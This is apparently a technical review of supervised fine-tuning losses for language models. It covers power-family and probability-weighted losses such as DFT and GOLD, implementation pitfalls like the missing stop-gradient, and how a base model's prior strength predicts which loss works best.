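Mean token probability rises when a model learns to predict the data better, but it can also rise when the model becomes overconfident, so a rise alone isn't evidence of either. In the 60/40 case, a model that matches the true frequencies gives the demonstrated token an average probability of 0.52. A model that puts all its probability on the more common token averages 0.60, though it has no more information about the data.

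Comparing the mean token probability with the mean of Σ p_i² would separate the two explanations. Σ p_i² is the chance that two independent draws from the model's distribution agree. If the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, the two means are equal, and here both are 0.52. For the overconfident model, the mean of Σ p_i² is 1 and the mean token probability is 0.60. The comparison has to use held-out demonstrations, because a model that has memorised its training data scores close to 1 on both.

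Wang and colleagues tracked this kind of concentration during training with DEFT, their variant of the power loss that sets α at each position to Σ p_i². For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average α rose from 0.65 to nearly 0.95 on mathematics and from 0.04 to 0.45 on the puzzles. They describe α as closely following the mean probability of the demonstrated tokens. That gives no sign of overconfidence, but the measurements come from training data. They also cover only DEFT, so we can't tell how much concentration would have risen under log-likelihood.

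### Variety and repeated sampling

Researchers in text generation had already used losses that reweight tokens by their probability, and understood them as trading variety for quality. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, describe this trade-off using precision, the share of a model's outputs that are plausible under the reference distribution, and recall, the share of the reference distribution that the outputs cover. Code generation needs high precision because programs have to run, while creative writing benefits more from recall.

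They show mathematically that three older losses all favour precision. GOLD multiplies each token's log-likelihood loss by √p, where p is the token's probability, and treats √p as a constant when computing the gradient. This gives the same gradient as the power loss at α = 0.5, so the model's optimal probabilities are proportional to the squares of the true frequencies. Trunc trains only on the examples to which the model assigns the highest probability, which amounts to applying a thresholded loss to whole responses.

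In theory, raising the temperature undoes the sharpening for any α below 1. At α = 0.5, a temperature of 2 turns 0.69 and 0.31 back into 0.60 and 0.40. This is impossible for α of 1 or more, because the optimum no longer contains the frequencies. Verine and colleagues explain why raising the temperature often fails even for α below 1. In most contexts only a few tokens are acceptable, but the softmax gives every token some probability. If 100,000 unacceptable tokens share just 0.1% of the probability equally, a temperature of 2 raises their combined share to about 88%.

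In an artificial case that they solve exactly, raising the temperature lowers precision. Recall may improve at first, but it also falls beyond some temperature. They therefore recommend training for recall, then lowering the temperature when quality matters more. They report that their recall-oriented losses improved recall in most experiments, and that these losses gave a better trade-off than log-likelihood with an adjusted temperature.

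The main accuracy figures for DFT and the linear-probability loss on mathematics are not enough to determine whether these losses reduce the variety of answers. Wu et al. and Li et al. both draw 16 answers per problem at temperature 1 and report the average share that is correct. The measure usually called pass@k instead counts a problem as solved if at least one of k answers is correct.

Average accuracy and pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts, can move in opposite directions. A model that solves three problems with probability 0.6 each and a fourth with probability 0.2 has an average accuracy of 50% and an expected pass@16 of 99%. If sharpening makes it always right on the first three and always wrong on the fourth, average accuracy rises to 75% but pass@16 falls to 75%. Li and colleagues report neither calibration error nor pass@k, so their gains could have come with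 such a loss of variety. A developer who plans to sample many answers and keep the best, or to continue with reinforcement learning, would also need to measure pass@k.

*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) took the opposite approach and measured it with repeated sampling. Its method, GEM, minimises the reverse KL divergence, Σ p_i·log(p_i/q_i), while rewarding entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's distribution is. Li and colleagues note that the optimum is proportional to q_i^(1/(1+γ)), where q_i is the true frequency and γ is the strength of the reward. With γ = 1, true frequencies of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.55 and 0.45, so the model is more varied than the data. Focal loss has a similar effect, with an optimum of about 0.54 and 0.46 when its own γ parameter has the common value of 2.

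Li and colleagues nevertheless call GEM strongly prior-leaning and place it on the same side of log-likelihood as the linear-probability loss. Its optimum puts it on the opposite side, since its exponent matches the power-family formula at α = −γ. The classification makes more sense as a description of training. According to *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, GEM makes sparse, targeted updates that preserve knowledge from pretraining, and this reduced forgetting keeps the output varied. A method can thus protect the prior during training even if its optimum is not a sharpened distribution.

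*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* compared GEM with log-likelihood on models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. With repeated sampling, GEM improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 5 points in chat and 8 points in code generation, and it often needed only half as many samples to match the baselines. It also reduced the "alignment tax", the loss of earlier abilities during fine-tuning, by 83%. These results show that log-likelihood can leave a model with too little variety for repeated sampling. A loss with a sharper optimum could make this problem worse, but measuring the effect requires pass@k results from models trained with that loss.

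## Writing the loss into a training run

The training code for a power loss differs from standard SFT code by a line or two. Wu and colleagues present DFT as a one-line change, though they derived it by rewriting SFT as reinforcement learning, without using the power family.

### DFT's derivation

For a given prompt, let P(y) be the probability that the model writes the complete response y, and let y* be the demonstration. The gradient of the SFT loss with respect to the model's parameters is

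−∇ log P(y*)

Wu and colleagues first write this as a sum over every response the model could produce. The indicator 1[y = y*] is 1 for the demonstration and 0 for any other response, so only one term is left:

−Σ 1[y = y*] · ∇ log P(y)

They then multiply and divide each term by P(y):

−Σ P(y) · (1[y = y*] / P(y)) · ∇ log P(y)

A sum weighted by P(y) is an average over responses sampled from the model. The policy gradient, the basic update in RL, is the average of r(y)·∇ log P(y) over such samples, where r(y) is the reward for response y. Apart from a minus sign, the SFT gradient is therefore a policy gradient in which the reward is 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else, and each response is also weighted by 1/P(y). The minus sign is there because SFT minimises a loss.

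Wu and colleagues blame this extra factor for SFT's weak generalisation. They cancel it by multiplying by P(y*), which gives the loss −sg[P(y*)]·log P(y*). Here sg stands for stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a computed quantity as a constant when differentiating. In the final version of DFT, they weight each token by its own probability instead:

L = −Σ sg[p]·log p

The derivative of log p is 1/p, so each token contributes −p·(1/p)·∇p = −∇p to the gradient. This is the gradient of the linear-probability loss, as Wu and colleagues confirm in their appendix.

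*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes the same update as imitation of a softened target. Standard SFT trains the model towards a distribution with all its probability on the demonstrated token. DFT's target mixes that distribution, with weight p, and the model's current predictions, with weight 1 − p, so it consists mostly of the model's own predictions when p is low. For a token at p = 0.1, the target probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and for a token at p = 0.9 it is 0.99.

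### Whether the factor is a mistake

According to Wu and colleagues, the factor 1/P(y) becomes excessively large when the model gives the demonstration a low probability, which leads to "disproportionately large gradients and training instability". But the factor is always multiplied by the probability of sampling the response, which cancels it. A model that gives a response a probability of 0.01 would sample it once in 100 attempts on average. That sample has a weight of 100 and the other 99 contribute nothing, so the average weight is 1, the same weight SFT gives every demonstration.

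*GFT* (2026) gives the general form of the rewriting, in which the factor is the ratio of the response's probability in the data to its probability under the model. This is importance sampling, a standard way to compute an average over one distribution from samples of another. The ratio makes the two averages equal, so removing it changes the objective. If Q(y) is the probability of response y in the data and P(y) is its probability under the model, SFT minimises −Σ Q(y)·log P(y), while the whole-response version of DFT minimises −Σ Q(y)·P(y). The second sum is the chance that a response sampled from the model matches one drawn from the data. *InfoSFT* (2026) also treats the two methods as having different objectives.

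Large importance weights do make estimates very noisy when an algorithm has only a few samples. In the example above, the weight is 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 99. SFT avoids this noise because it takes the demonstration from the dataset instead of sampling from the model. The gradient on the demonstrated token's logit has magnitude 1 − p, which stays below 1 however unlikely the token is.

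The comparison with RL doesn't determine which tokens should get less weight, either. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) also starts from the SFT gradient and turns to the estimators used in RL, but it calls the uniform weight of 1 "strictly principled" as maximum likelihood. It argues instead that full-strength updates are inefficient on responses the model has already mastered. DFT, by contrast, gives more weight to responses that already have high probability under the model.

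Wu and colleagues also compare DFT's uniform reward to RL with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check gives every correct response the same reward. But with one demonstration per prompt, DFT rewards the model only for reproducing that demonstration, so a different correct solution earns nothing. The token-level version also keeps teacher forcing, which means the model predicts each token from the demonstration's preceding text rather than its own. Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that averaging over the model's choices of the next token does not change this. DFT therefore lacks two features that could explain why RL generalises better: credit for alternative solutions and practice in continuing from the model's own mistakes.

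DFT clearly outperformed standard SFT in Wu and colleagues' mathematics experiments. Those results are empirical support for using a different loss, and the derivation adds little to that support.

### The code, and why it needs a stop-gradient

The following pseudocode covers the whole power family. Setting `alpha` to 0 gives log-likelihood, and setting it to 1 gives DFT.

```
logits = model(prompt + response)
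logp   = log_softmax(logits), read off at each actual next token
weight = stop_gradient(exp(alpha * logp))      # p^alpha
loss   = -sum(mask * weight * logp) / sum(mask)
```

The mask is 1 for response tokens and 0 for everything else. In PyTorch, a machine-learning library, calling `.detach()` on the weight p^α stops gradients from flowing through it. Apart from the division by the number of tokens, each response token then contributes −p^α·∇ log p = −p^(α−1)·∇p, the gradient of (1 − p^α)/α.

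Without the stop-gradient at α = 1, the program differentiates −p log p as an ordinary function. The product rule gives

d/dp (−p log p) = −(1 + log p)

This is negative only when log p is greater than −1, or p is greater than 1/e (about 0.37). Gradient descent raises the probability of the demonstrated token, as it should, when p is above that threshold, but lowers it further when p is below.

At p = 0.1, log p is −2.30 and the derivative is +1.30. Multiplying by p(1 − p) = 0.09 gives a gradient of +0.117 on the logit, so a descent step lowers the logit. The table shows the result of one step with a learning rate of 1 and a two-token vocabulary.

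| Loss at p = 0.1 | Change in the demonstrated token's logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| −log p | +0.90 | 0.40 |
| −sg[p]·log p | +0.09 | 0.117 |
| −p log p without stop-gradient | −0.117 | 0.081 |

The error grows relative to the correct update as the token's probability p falls. At p = 0.01, the wrong update is 3.6 times as strong as the correct one.

For other values of α, the sign changes at p = e^(−1/α). At α = 0.1 this is about 0.00005, so the mistake would affect few tokens. At α = 10 it is about 0.90, so training would lower the probability of every demonstrated token below that threshold.

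Omitting the stop-gradient is an easy mistake to make and a hard one to notice. Wu and colleagues include it in their equations but leave it out when they compare DFT with focal loss, describing DFT as "−p log(p)". The stop-gradient changes the gradient but not the value of the loss, so both versions give a loss of 0.23 at p = 0.1. On familiar material, most tokens start with probabilities above 0.37, which still rise without the stop-gradient, so a run on mathematics could improve despite the bug.

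Even with correct code, the reported DFT loss is a poor guide to progress. The value −p log p is zero at both p = 0 and p = 1 and peaks at p = 1/e. If a token's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2, its reported loss also rises, from 0.23 to 0.32. Recording the mean of −log p or 1 − p separately is better.

A developer can avoid both problems by coding the power loss directly:

```
loss = sum(mask * (1 - exp(alpha * logp)) / alpha) / sum(mask)
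```

This version needs no stop-gradient because the program should differentiate through the probability. Its loss value falls whenever a demonstrated token becomes more likely. It doesn't work at α = 0, where the code must use −log p instead. Either version can easily be tested on a single token, where p = 0.1 and α = 1 should give a gradient of −0.09 on the demonstrated token's logit.

### Whole responses and single tokens

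In the paper that introduced the power family to fine-tuning, Li and colleagues define their general loss as f applied to the probability of the whole response, and set this equal to the sum of f over the token probabilities. Among differentiable losses, only log-likelihood and its rescaled versions make the two equal for all probabilities. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.5, the linear-probability loss of the whole response is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, while the token losses add up to 1. The rest of their gradient analysis uses the token-level sum, as does the pseudocode above.

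The choice has a large effect on training. If P is the probability of the whole response, the gradient of 1 − P is

−P · Σ ∇ log p

summed over the tokens. The sum is the log-likelihood gradient, and P multiplies all of it equally. A whole-response loss therefore never shifts weight from one token to another within a response. It only changes how much each response counts relative to others.

Even that effect is too extreme for long responses. If a response has 1,000 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, P is 0.8^1000, or about 10^−97. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 10^−45, so the weight becomes exactly zero. Higher precision or a constant multiplier would not solve the problem, because the weights also differ enormously between responses. A second response of the same length with token probabilities of 0.81 would get about 250,000 times the weight of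 the first. In most batches, one response would determine nearly the whole update.

Wu and colleagues tested the alternatives on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for mathematics. Weighting by the probability P of the whole response gave an average accuracy of 15.75%, slightly below the base model's 15.92% before fine-tuning. Weighting by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, P^(1/N) for a response of N tokens (0.8 in the example above), gave 17.21%. Standard SFT reached 18.01%, and token-level DFT reached 31.58%.

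They attribute the geometric mean's poor result to a weak training signal. This is not very convincing, because a geometric mean is usually of the same order as the token probabilities, and the AdamW optimiser they use largely cancels a uniform reduction in the gradient. More likely, the result is poor because this version, too, gives every token in a response the same multiplier. If so, DFT's advantage comes from reweighting tokens within a response, and favouring whole responses that have high probability under the model adds little. However, the comparison covers only one model.

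Wu and colleagues introduce the token-level version to remedy numerical instability, following common practice in RL. It is a different objective from the whole-response loss, not an approximation of it. The whole-response loss rewards reproducing the complete demonstration, while the token-level loss gives credit for each token separately, assuming all earlier tokens were correct.

### GOLD, an earlier method with the same weight

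Several years before DFT, Pang and He's *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (2020, published at ICLR 2021) introduced GOLD, which weights demonstrations by the model's own probabilities. Like DFT, GOLD starts from the policy gradient, but it is designed to estimate that gradient from existing demonstrations without sampling from the model. This requires importance weights in the opposite direction, with the model's probability divided by the probability under the process that wrote the demonstrations.

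The exact weight is a product of such ratios over all the tokens so far. Pang and He found that training with these products was sensitive to its settings and slow to converge, so they kept only the current token's ratio. They didn't know the denominator, so they treated every demonstration as equally likely, which made the denominator a constant they could drop. Each token's log-likelihood gradient was then weighted by p times an estimate of future reward. Verine and colleagues give GOLD's weight as √p, but the original formula uses p.

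The simplest variant gives a reward of 1 at the end of every demonstration. Without discounting, the estimated future reward is then 1 at every token, so the formula reduces to DFT's gradient. Wu and colleagues object that GOLD relies on an unknown distribution of demonstrations and a restrictive assumption about it. That is a fair criticism of the derivation, but the resulting updates are the same in this case.

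Pang and He tested this variant on a model that writes questions about a passage. It raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts, from 14.23 to 14.96. It also raised perplexity on held-out text, the exponential of the mean log-likelihood loss per token, from 29 to 111. This rise is expected from a loss that doesn't reward accurate probabilities. A variant that estimated the quality of each demonstration reached a BLEU of 16.10, so the weight p accounted for less than half of the total gain. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) later found that GOLD had the highest repetition rate and the lowest diversity of the methods it compared.

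GOLD also included safeguards that the basic DFT formula lacks. Pang and He started from a model already trained with log-likelihood, so the token weights were informative from the beginning. They computed these weights with a copy of the model that they updated only periodically. They also set a minimum weight, trying values up to 0.2. With a minimum of 0.1, a token at p = 0.01 gets ten times the weight it gets under DFT. Adding the minimum to the pseudocode only requires replacing `weight` with the larger of `weight` and the minimum.

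Another option is to weight each token by the model's probability divided by that of a separate reference model. According to *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), Qin and Springenberg's importance-weighted SFT uses this ratio and limits it to between 0.2 and 1.8. If the reference is the starting model, all the weights equal 1 at first, so training begins as ordinary log-likelihood. A low probability under the starting model therefore doesn't reduce a token's weight, but the method needs a second model.

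### The remaining settings

The formulas leave several choices open, and two implementations of the same loss can differ in all of them.

The way the loss is averaged determines how much each response counts. The pseudocode divides by the number of response tokens in the batch, so every token counts equally before weighting. If the code averages within each response and then across responses, a token in a 100-token response counts ten times as much as one in a 1,000-token response. The same discrepancy can arise by accident when a program splits a batch into smaller pieces, averages within each piece, and then averages the results. For a thresholded loss, the developer must also decide whether the denominator includes the skipped tokens. Leaving them out gives the remaining tokens larger gradients, especially in batches where few tokens pass the threshold.

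The mask should exclude the prompt and any padding, since the goal is to learn the response. It should include the end-of-response marker, or the model gets no training in when to stop. Even then, the linear-probability loss can give this marker very little weight. If the base model assigns it a probability of 0.001, its token weight is about 0.001, compared with 0.999 under log-likelihood.

The safest approach is to convert the logits to 32-bit numbers and compute log p with a log-softmax. Computing p first and then taking its logarithm can fail. In 16-bit half precision, a probability below about 3 × 10^−8 rounds to zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and multiplying the two gives an undefined value that can ruin the whole update. Large values of α also magnify rounding errors, because computing p^α as exp(α log p) multiplies any error in log p by α.

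The last choice is whether to rescale the weights to compensate for the smaller gradients. In the earlier batch of 80 likely and 20 unlikely tokens, the linear-probability loss reduces the total token weight from 22 to 5.6, so restoring the original total requires multiplying the weights by about 3.9. Dividing by the mean of the weights p, which is 0.78, raises the total only to 7.2, because the tokens with the largest p have the smallest errors, 1 − p.

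Multiplying the loss by a constant has little effect with AdamW, but there are exceptions. Many training programs clip gradients above a fixed size, which may affect log-likelihood more often than a loss with smaller gradients. If the total loss includes another term, such as a penalty for drifting from the base model, shrinking the main loss makes that term relatively stronger. With plain gradient descent, multiplying the loss by a constant is the same as changing the learning rate, so a fair comparison requires tuning the learning rate for each loss. A factor recomputed for every batch increases the influence of batches in which the model assigns most tokens low probability, which partly reverses the weighting that the loss was meant to introduce.

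## Measuring how strong the model's prior is on the target data

A developer who uses the power family must still choose α. Li and colleagues base this choice on prior strength, or how well the base model already predicts the target data. They estimate it with the mean token probability over the training set, which a developer can compute before training.

### Taking the measurement

The procedure starts with a random sample of demonstrations in the same prompt format as the training run. The base model processes each one once, with teacher forcing, and the program records the probability of every response token. With `logp` and `mask` as in the earlier pseudocode, the rest is two lines:

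```
p = exp(logp[mask == 1])      # every response token in the sample
report mean(p), mean(-log(p)), quantiles(p), mean(p > 0.55)
```

Li and colleagues average the probabilities of all the tokens, so a long demonstration counts for more than a short one. The demonstration "Summing gives 12", whose tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.50 and 0.90, has a mean of 0.47.

A few hundred demonstrations are probably enough to measure the prior. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested a related statistic that combines token probabilities with token ranks. It predicted fine-tuning results as well from 200 responses per dataset as from 5,000.

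This table combines Li and colleagues' measurements with the same models' accuracy before fine-tuning. Accuracy is the average over five benchmarks for mathematics, the average over ten for medicine, and the rate of exact matches for the puzzles.

| Data | Base model | Mean p | Tokens above 0.55 | Accuracy before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.80 or 0.76 | 72.8% | 0.9% |
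| | DeepSeekMath-7B | 0.76 | 76.7% | 2.5% |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.80 | 80.6% | 15.0% |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 81.2% | 20.2% |
| Medicine | LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.50 | – | 19.5% |
| | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.53 | – | 21.9% |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.56 | – | 18.6% |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.59 | – | 27.6% |
| Figlet-font puzzles | LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.01 | – | 0% |
| | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.01 | – | 0% |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.01 | – | 0% |
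| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | – | 0% |

LLaMA-3.1-8B has two figures for mathematics because the main text gives 0.76, while the appendix gives 0.80 and assigns 0.76 to DeepSeekMath-7B. The lower figure fits better with the share of tokens above 0.55. LLaMA's share is 7.8 percentage points below that of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so its mean should be about 0.74 if the tokens on each side of the cut-off have similar averages in both models.

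Li and colleagues call mathematics "model-strong", medicine "model-intermediate" and the puzzles "model-weak". The linear-probability loss did better in mathematics, log-likelihood did better on the puzzles, and the two performed similarly in medicine. These measurements can't show where the better loss changes, because none fall between 0.07 and 0.50 or between 0.59 and 0.76. The cut-off of 0.55 doesn't mark that point either, because it comes from an assumption in their theory. They report the share above it only for mathematics.

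### The share of the pretraining data

Their other criterion is how much of the pretraining data comes from the domain. For mathematics, they cite a figure of about 25% from the Llama 3 report and note that DeepSeekMath and Qwen2.5-Math were explicitly pretrained on mathematical text. They treat medicine as partly covered and the puzzles as not covered.

This criterion requires no computation, but many developers don't publish their data mixtures. A domain is also a coarse category, since a corpus can contain plenty of mathematics but few worked solutions in the style of the demonstrations. The share doesn't distinguish a small model from a large one trained on the same mixture, although the large one usually predicts text better. The two criteria can also disagree, as they do on the medical data, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B has the highest mean probability of the four models even though it specialises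 in mathematics.

### Different data with the same mean

Suppose the model gives every token in one dataset a probability of 0.5, while in a second dataset it gives half the tokens 0.99 and the other half 0.01. The mean is 0.5 in both, about the same as for the medical data. In the first dataset, every loss in the power family weights all tokens equally, so the choice of α initially changes only the scale of the gradient, and AdamW largely cancels that change.

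In the split dataset, α makes a large difference. Tokens with probability 0.01 receive 99% of the total weight under log-likelihood, 50% under the linear-probability loss and practically none at α = 10. Log-likelihood is the natural choice if those tokens contain the skill the developer wants to teach, but a higher α or a threshold makes more sense if they are mistakes and arbitrary wording. The mean of −log p at least separates the two datasets, since it is 0.69 for the uniform one and 2.31 for the split one.

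Real demonstrations are probably closer to the split dataset. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) measured next-token entropy, the spread of the model's predictions, in reasoning that a model had written itself. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, so the model was almost certain of them, and only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar skew in two mathematics training sets. If half the tokens in a dataset have probabilities close to 1, the overall mean can't fall much below 0.5, however badly the model predicts the rest. A mean of 0.80 would then imply a mean of only about 0.60 for the other half.

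The quantiles show this spread directly. It also helps to compute separate means for the rationale and the final answer, and to read a sample of the tokens with probabilities below 0.05, because summary statistics don't show why those tokens are unlikely.

### What raises the mean besides ability

Predictable formatting raises the mean token probability. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) found that the low-entropy tokens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses were typically word endings, code fragments and parts of formulas. Copied text also raises the mean. If a demonstration restates the question in 50 tokens with probability 0.99 each and then solves it in 50 tokens with probability 0.30 each, its mean is about 0.65. Even a high probability on the final answer may show only that the model can copy. According to *The Readout Shortcut* (2026), small models answer arithmetic problems mainly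 by copying a number from a particular position in the written reasoning.

This makes the domains harder to compare. Li and colleagues describe the training signal as sparse in mathematics and medicine but dense in the puzzles, where the response is presumably little more than the answer. Part of the gap between 0.80 and 0.01 may therefore come from the form of the responses.

Teacher forcing also raises the mean probability because it supplies a correct beginning. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains this problem, which Bachmann and Nagarajan identified in 2024. In one kind of path-finding task, several branches leave the starting point but only one leads to the goal, so choosing the first step requires planning. Once the demonstration has revealed that step, the model can simply follow the branch. If the first step has a probability of 0.2 and the nine later steps have 0.99 each,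 the mean is 0.91, but the model would write the whole route only 18% of the time. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) describes models that reached 100% accuracy in training on such tasks and failed completely when they had to generate the path themselves.

A bad prefix has the opposite effect. *Knowing When to Teach* (2026) selected problems that a student model got wrong but a teacher model with privileged information could solve from scratch. When the teacher had to continue the student's attempt, it failed more often the longer that attempt was. A mean measured only on correct prefixes therefore describes the most favourable case.

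If a model assigns high probability to an error in a demonstration, a likelihood-based measure of its prior counts that error as knowledge. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) used Qwen3-8B to compute the likelihood of incorrect steps in mathematical solutions. The average was 0.33 for errors by language models and 0.11 for errors by human students. A model can therefore assign high likelihood to errors in a dataset written by another model, and low likelihood to human work because of its style.

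Models can also be confident in their errors. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) examined the tokens where mathematical solutions go wrong. In the Qwen3 models and Gemma-3-4B, most of these tokens were the model's top choice, though in the Llama models fewer than half were. Confidence is still some guide to correctness. *Cliff Tokens* found higher uncertainty at these tokens than elsewhere, and in *ReThinker* (2026), correct answers clustered at lower perplexity than incorrect ones. Li and colleagues warn that predicted probability can diverge from ability when a model is miscalibrated or hallucinates confidently.

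Overconfidence raises the mean probability, so a worse model can score higher than a better one. Suppose each token is a choice between two options. A model that favours the demonstrated option 70% of the time, always with confidence 0.6, has a mean probability of 0.54. A model that favours it only 65% of the time, but always with confidence 0.95, has a mean of 0.64.

The mean of −log p ranks these two correctly, at 0.63 and 1.08, but it can penalise a better model for excessive confidence. A model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.99 scores 0.93, which is worse than the cautious model's 0.63. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case and shows how much extra accuracy a more confident model needs to get a lower perplexity. The paper also shows that averages over long sequences can hide a decisive error.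 In its example, Gemma 3 4B had to copy a string of zeros ending in a single 1. As the string grew, the model's chance of copying it correctly collapsed, while its average score approached that for a string of zeros alone.

### Accuracy, sampling and entropy as alternatives

Zero-shot accuracy, the share of problems a model solves without examples in the prompt, avoids several of these difficulties because the model continues its own text and only the answer is graded. In mathematics, the four models' mean probabilities lie within 0.05 of each other, but their accuracies range from 0.9% to 20.2%. Some of this range may reflect format, since a base model can solve a problem and still fail to present the answer in a form the grader accepts. The share of tokens with probability above 0.55 ranks the four models in the same order as accuracy, but four models are too few to establish a pattern.

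On the puzzles, mean probability is more informative than accuracy. All four models start with no exact matches, but Qwen2.5-7B starts with a mean probability of 0.07, compared with 0.01 for the others, and it was the only one that later learned to solve a substantial share of them.

Li and colleagues don't apply a single criterion throughout. They classify instruction tuning in low-resource languages as model-weak because of low zero-shot accuracy and limited pretraining exposure, without giving a mean probability. On OpenBookQA, a set of factual and commonsense questions, their base models start at 81% to 82% accuracy, yet they label the task model-weak with the original answers and model-strong after they add wrong ones. The models' knowledge is the same in both cases, so the labels can't measure prior strength.

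Sampling success extends zero-shot accuracy by drawing many responses to each problem and counting the correct ones. It can reveal an ability the model shows only occasionally, but it requires a reliable checker and far more computation than a single pass over the demonstrations. It is also imprecise for rare behaviour. If none of 100 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%.

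Next-token entropy provides information that the demonstrated token's probability doesn't, because it depends on the model's whole distribution. In *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026) give the example of "essentially", which may have a low probability simply because "basically" would fit equally well, in which case entropy is high. If the demonstration gives 6 as the answer but the model is almost certain of 5, both probability and entropy are low, and the model's prediction does conflict with the data. On the puzzles, Wang and colleagues' Σ p_i² started low, which suggests that their Llama model was uncertain rather than confidently wrong.

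Entropy is also ambiguous, because a model can be uncertain about an important decision or merely about phrasing. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* interprets high-entropy tokens as meaningful forks in the reasoning, but *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of them served to plan the solution. Yu, Wei and colleagues inserted noise into training data and measured how much of it fell in the 10% of tokens that each method weighted most heavily. The share was 55% for entropy-based weights, 40% for probability-based weights and 26% for their own combination of the two signals, which is still well above the 10% expected by chance. Several losses nevertheless use entropy to adjust each token's weight during training.

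### Predicting the result of fine-tuning

Larger studies have tested whether such measures predict how well fine-tuning works. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape …*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models on ten datasets. For many models and tasks, training on datasets with lower perplexity under the base model led to larger gains.

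Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, seem to contradict this. They fine-tuned 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model and tried to predict which of each pair would perform better. Predictions based on perplexity were right for only 33% to 38% of pairs, which is worse than chance. Those based on accuracy with one or five examples in the prompt were right for 44% to 77%, depending on the tasks. But they measured perplexity on a general text collection, whereas Harada and colleagues measured it on the fine-tuning data. Some variants had also been trained to fill gaps in text, which could worsen their next-token predictions without making them harder to fine-tune.

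Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the most familiar data isn't always the best to train on. They trained five student models on reasoning by 11 teacher models. The mean of −log p had an average rank correlation of 0.49, in absolute value, with the students' later accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B reached 47.6% accuracy after training on the most familiar of six datasets, which had a mean of 0.55. It reached 52.0% after training on a less familiar one, with a mean of 0.65, and 42.7% after training on the least familiar, with a mean of 1.36.

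Their better predictor, with a correlation of 0.86, is the average rank of the demonstrated tokens, capped at 100, divided by the average −log p. It favours data that are new to the model but not too unfamiliar, with tokens that have low probabilities but still rank near the top of the model's predictions. A developer can compute ranks in the same pass as probabilities. However, none of these three studies varied the loss, and a measure that predicts how well a dataset works with standard SFT may not predict whether another loss would work better.

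## What experiments found with strong, middling and weak priors

Li and colleagues tested whether prior strength determines which loss works best by training the same model on the same data with different losses, in each of seven domains. They call the resulting pattern the "model-capability continuum". Losses that favour likely tokens beat log-likelihood when the base model already predicts the demonstrations well, but lose to it when the base model predicts them badly. For the region in between, they write on their conference poster that there is "No Obvious winner".

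Li and colleagues also prove a theorem about the two extremes, but it relies on strong simplifying assumptions, so the evidence for the continuum comes from the experiments.

### Mathematics

The largest gains come from mathematics. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned base models on 100,000 problems from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of 859,000 problems with worked solutions, and Li and colleagues used 67,000 problems from the same collection. Both teams averaged accuracy over five benchmarks, with 16 answers per problem. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* later repeated the experiment with 67,000 problems and added a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In this table, the linear-probability column includes DFT, which has the same gradient.

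| Source | Base model | Before | Log-likelihood | Linear probability | Log-likelihood, p ≥ 0.2 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 | – |
| | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 | – |
| | DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 | – |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 | – |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 | – |
| Li and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 6.49 | 10.56 | 10.33 |
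| | DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.49 | 11.10 | 19.11 | 18.65 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 14.97 | 17.00 | 32.75 | 32.04 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.23 | 22.67 | 36.51 | 38.16 |
| *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.26 | 12.99 | 24.20 | – |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 14.92 | 16.72 | 32.94 | – |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 15.76 | 23.88 | 37.33 | – |

The linear-probability loss does better in all twelve comparisons, and its scores for any one model differ by less than 1.5 points between teams, so a coding error or a lucky run is unlikely to explain the result. The agreement is weaker evidence that the loss would do as well on other data, because Li and colleagues largely copied Wu and colleagues' set-up, and the later paper largely copied the set-up of Li and colleagues.

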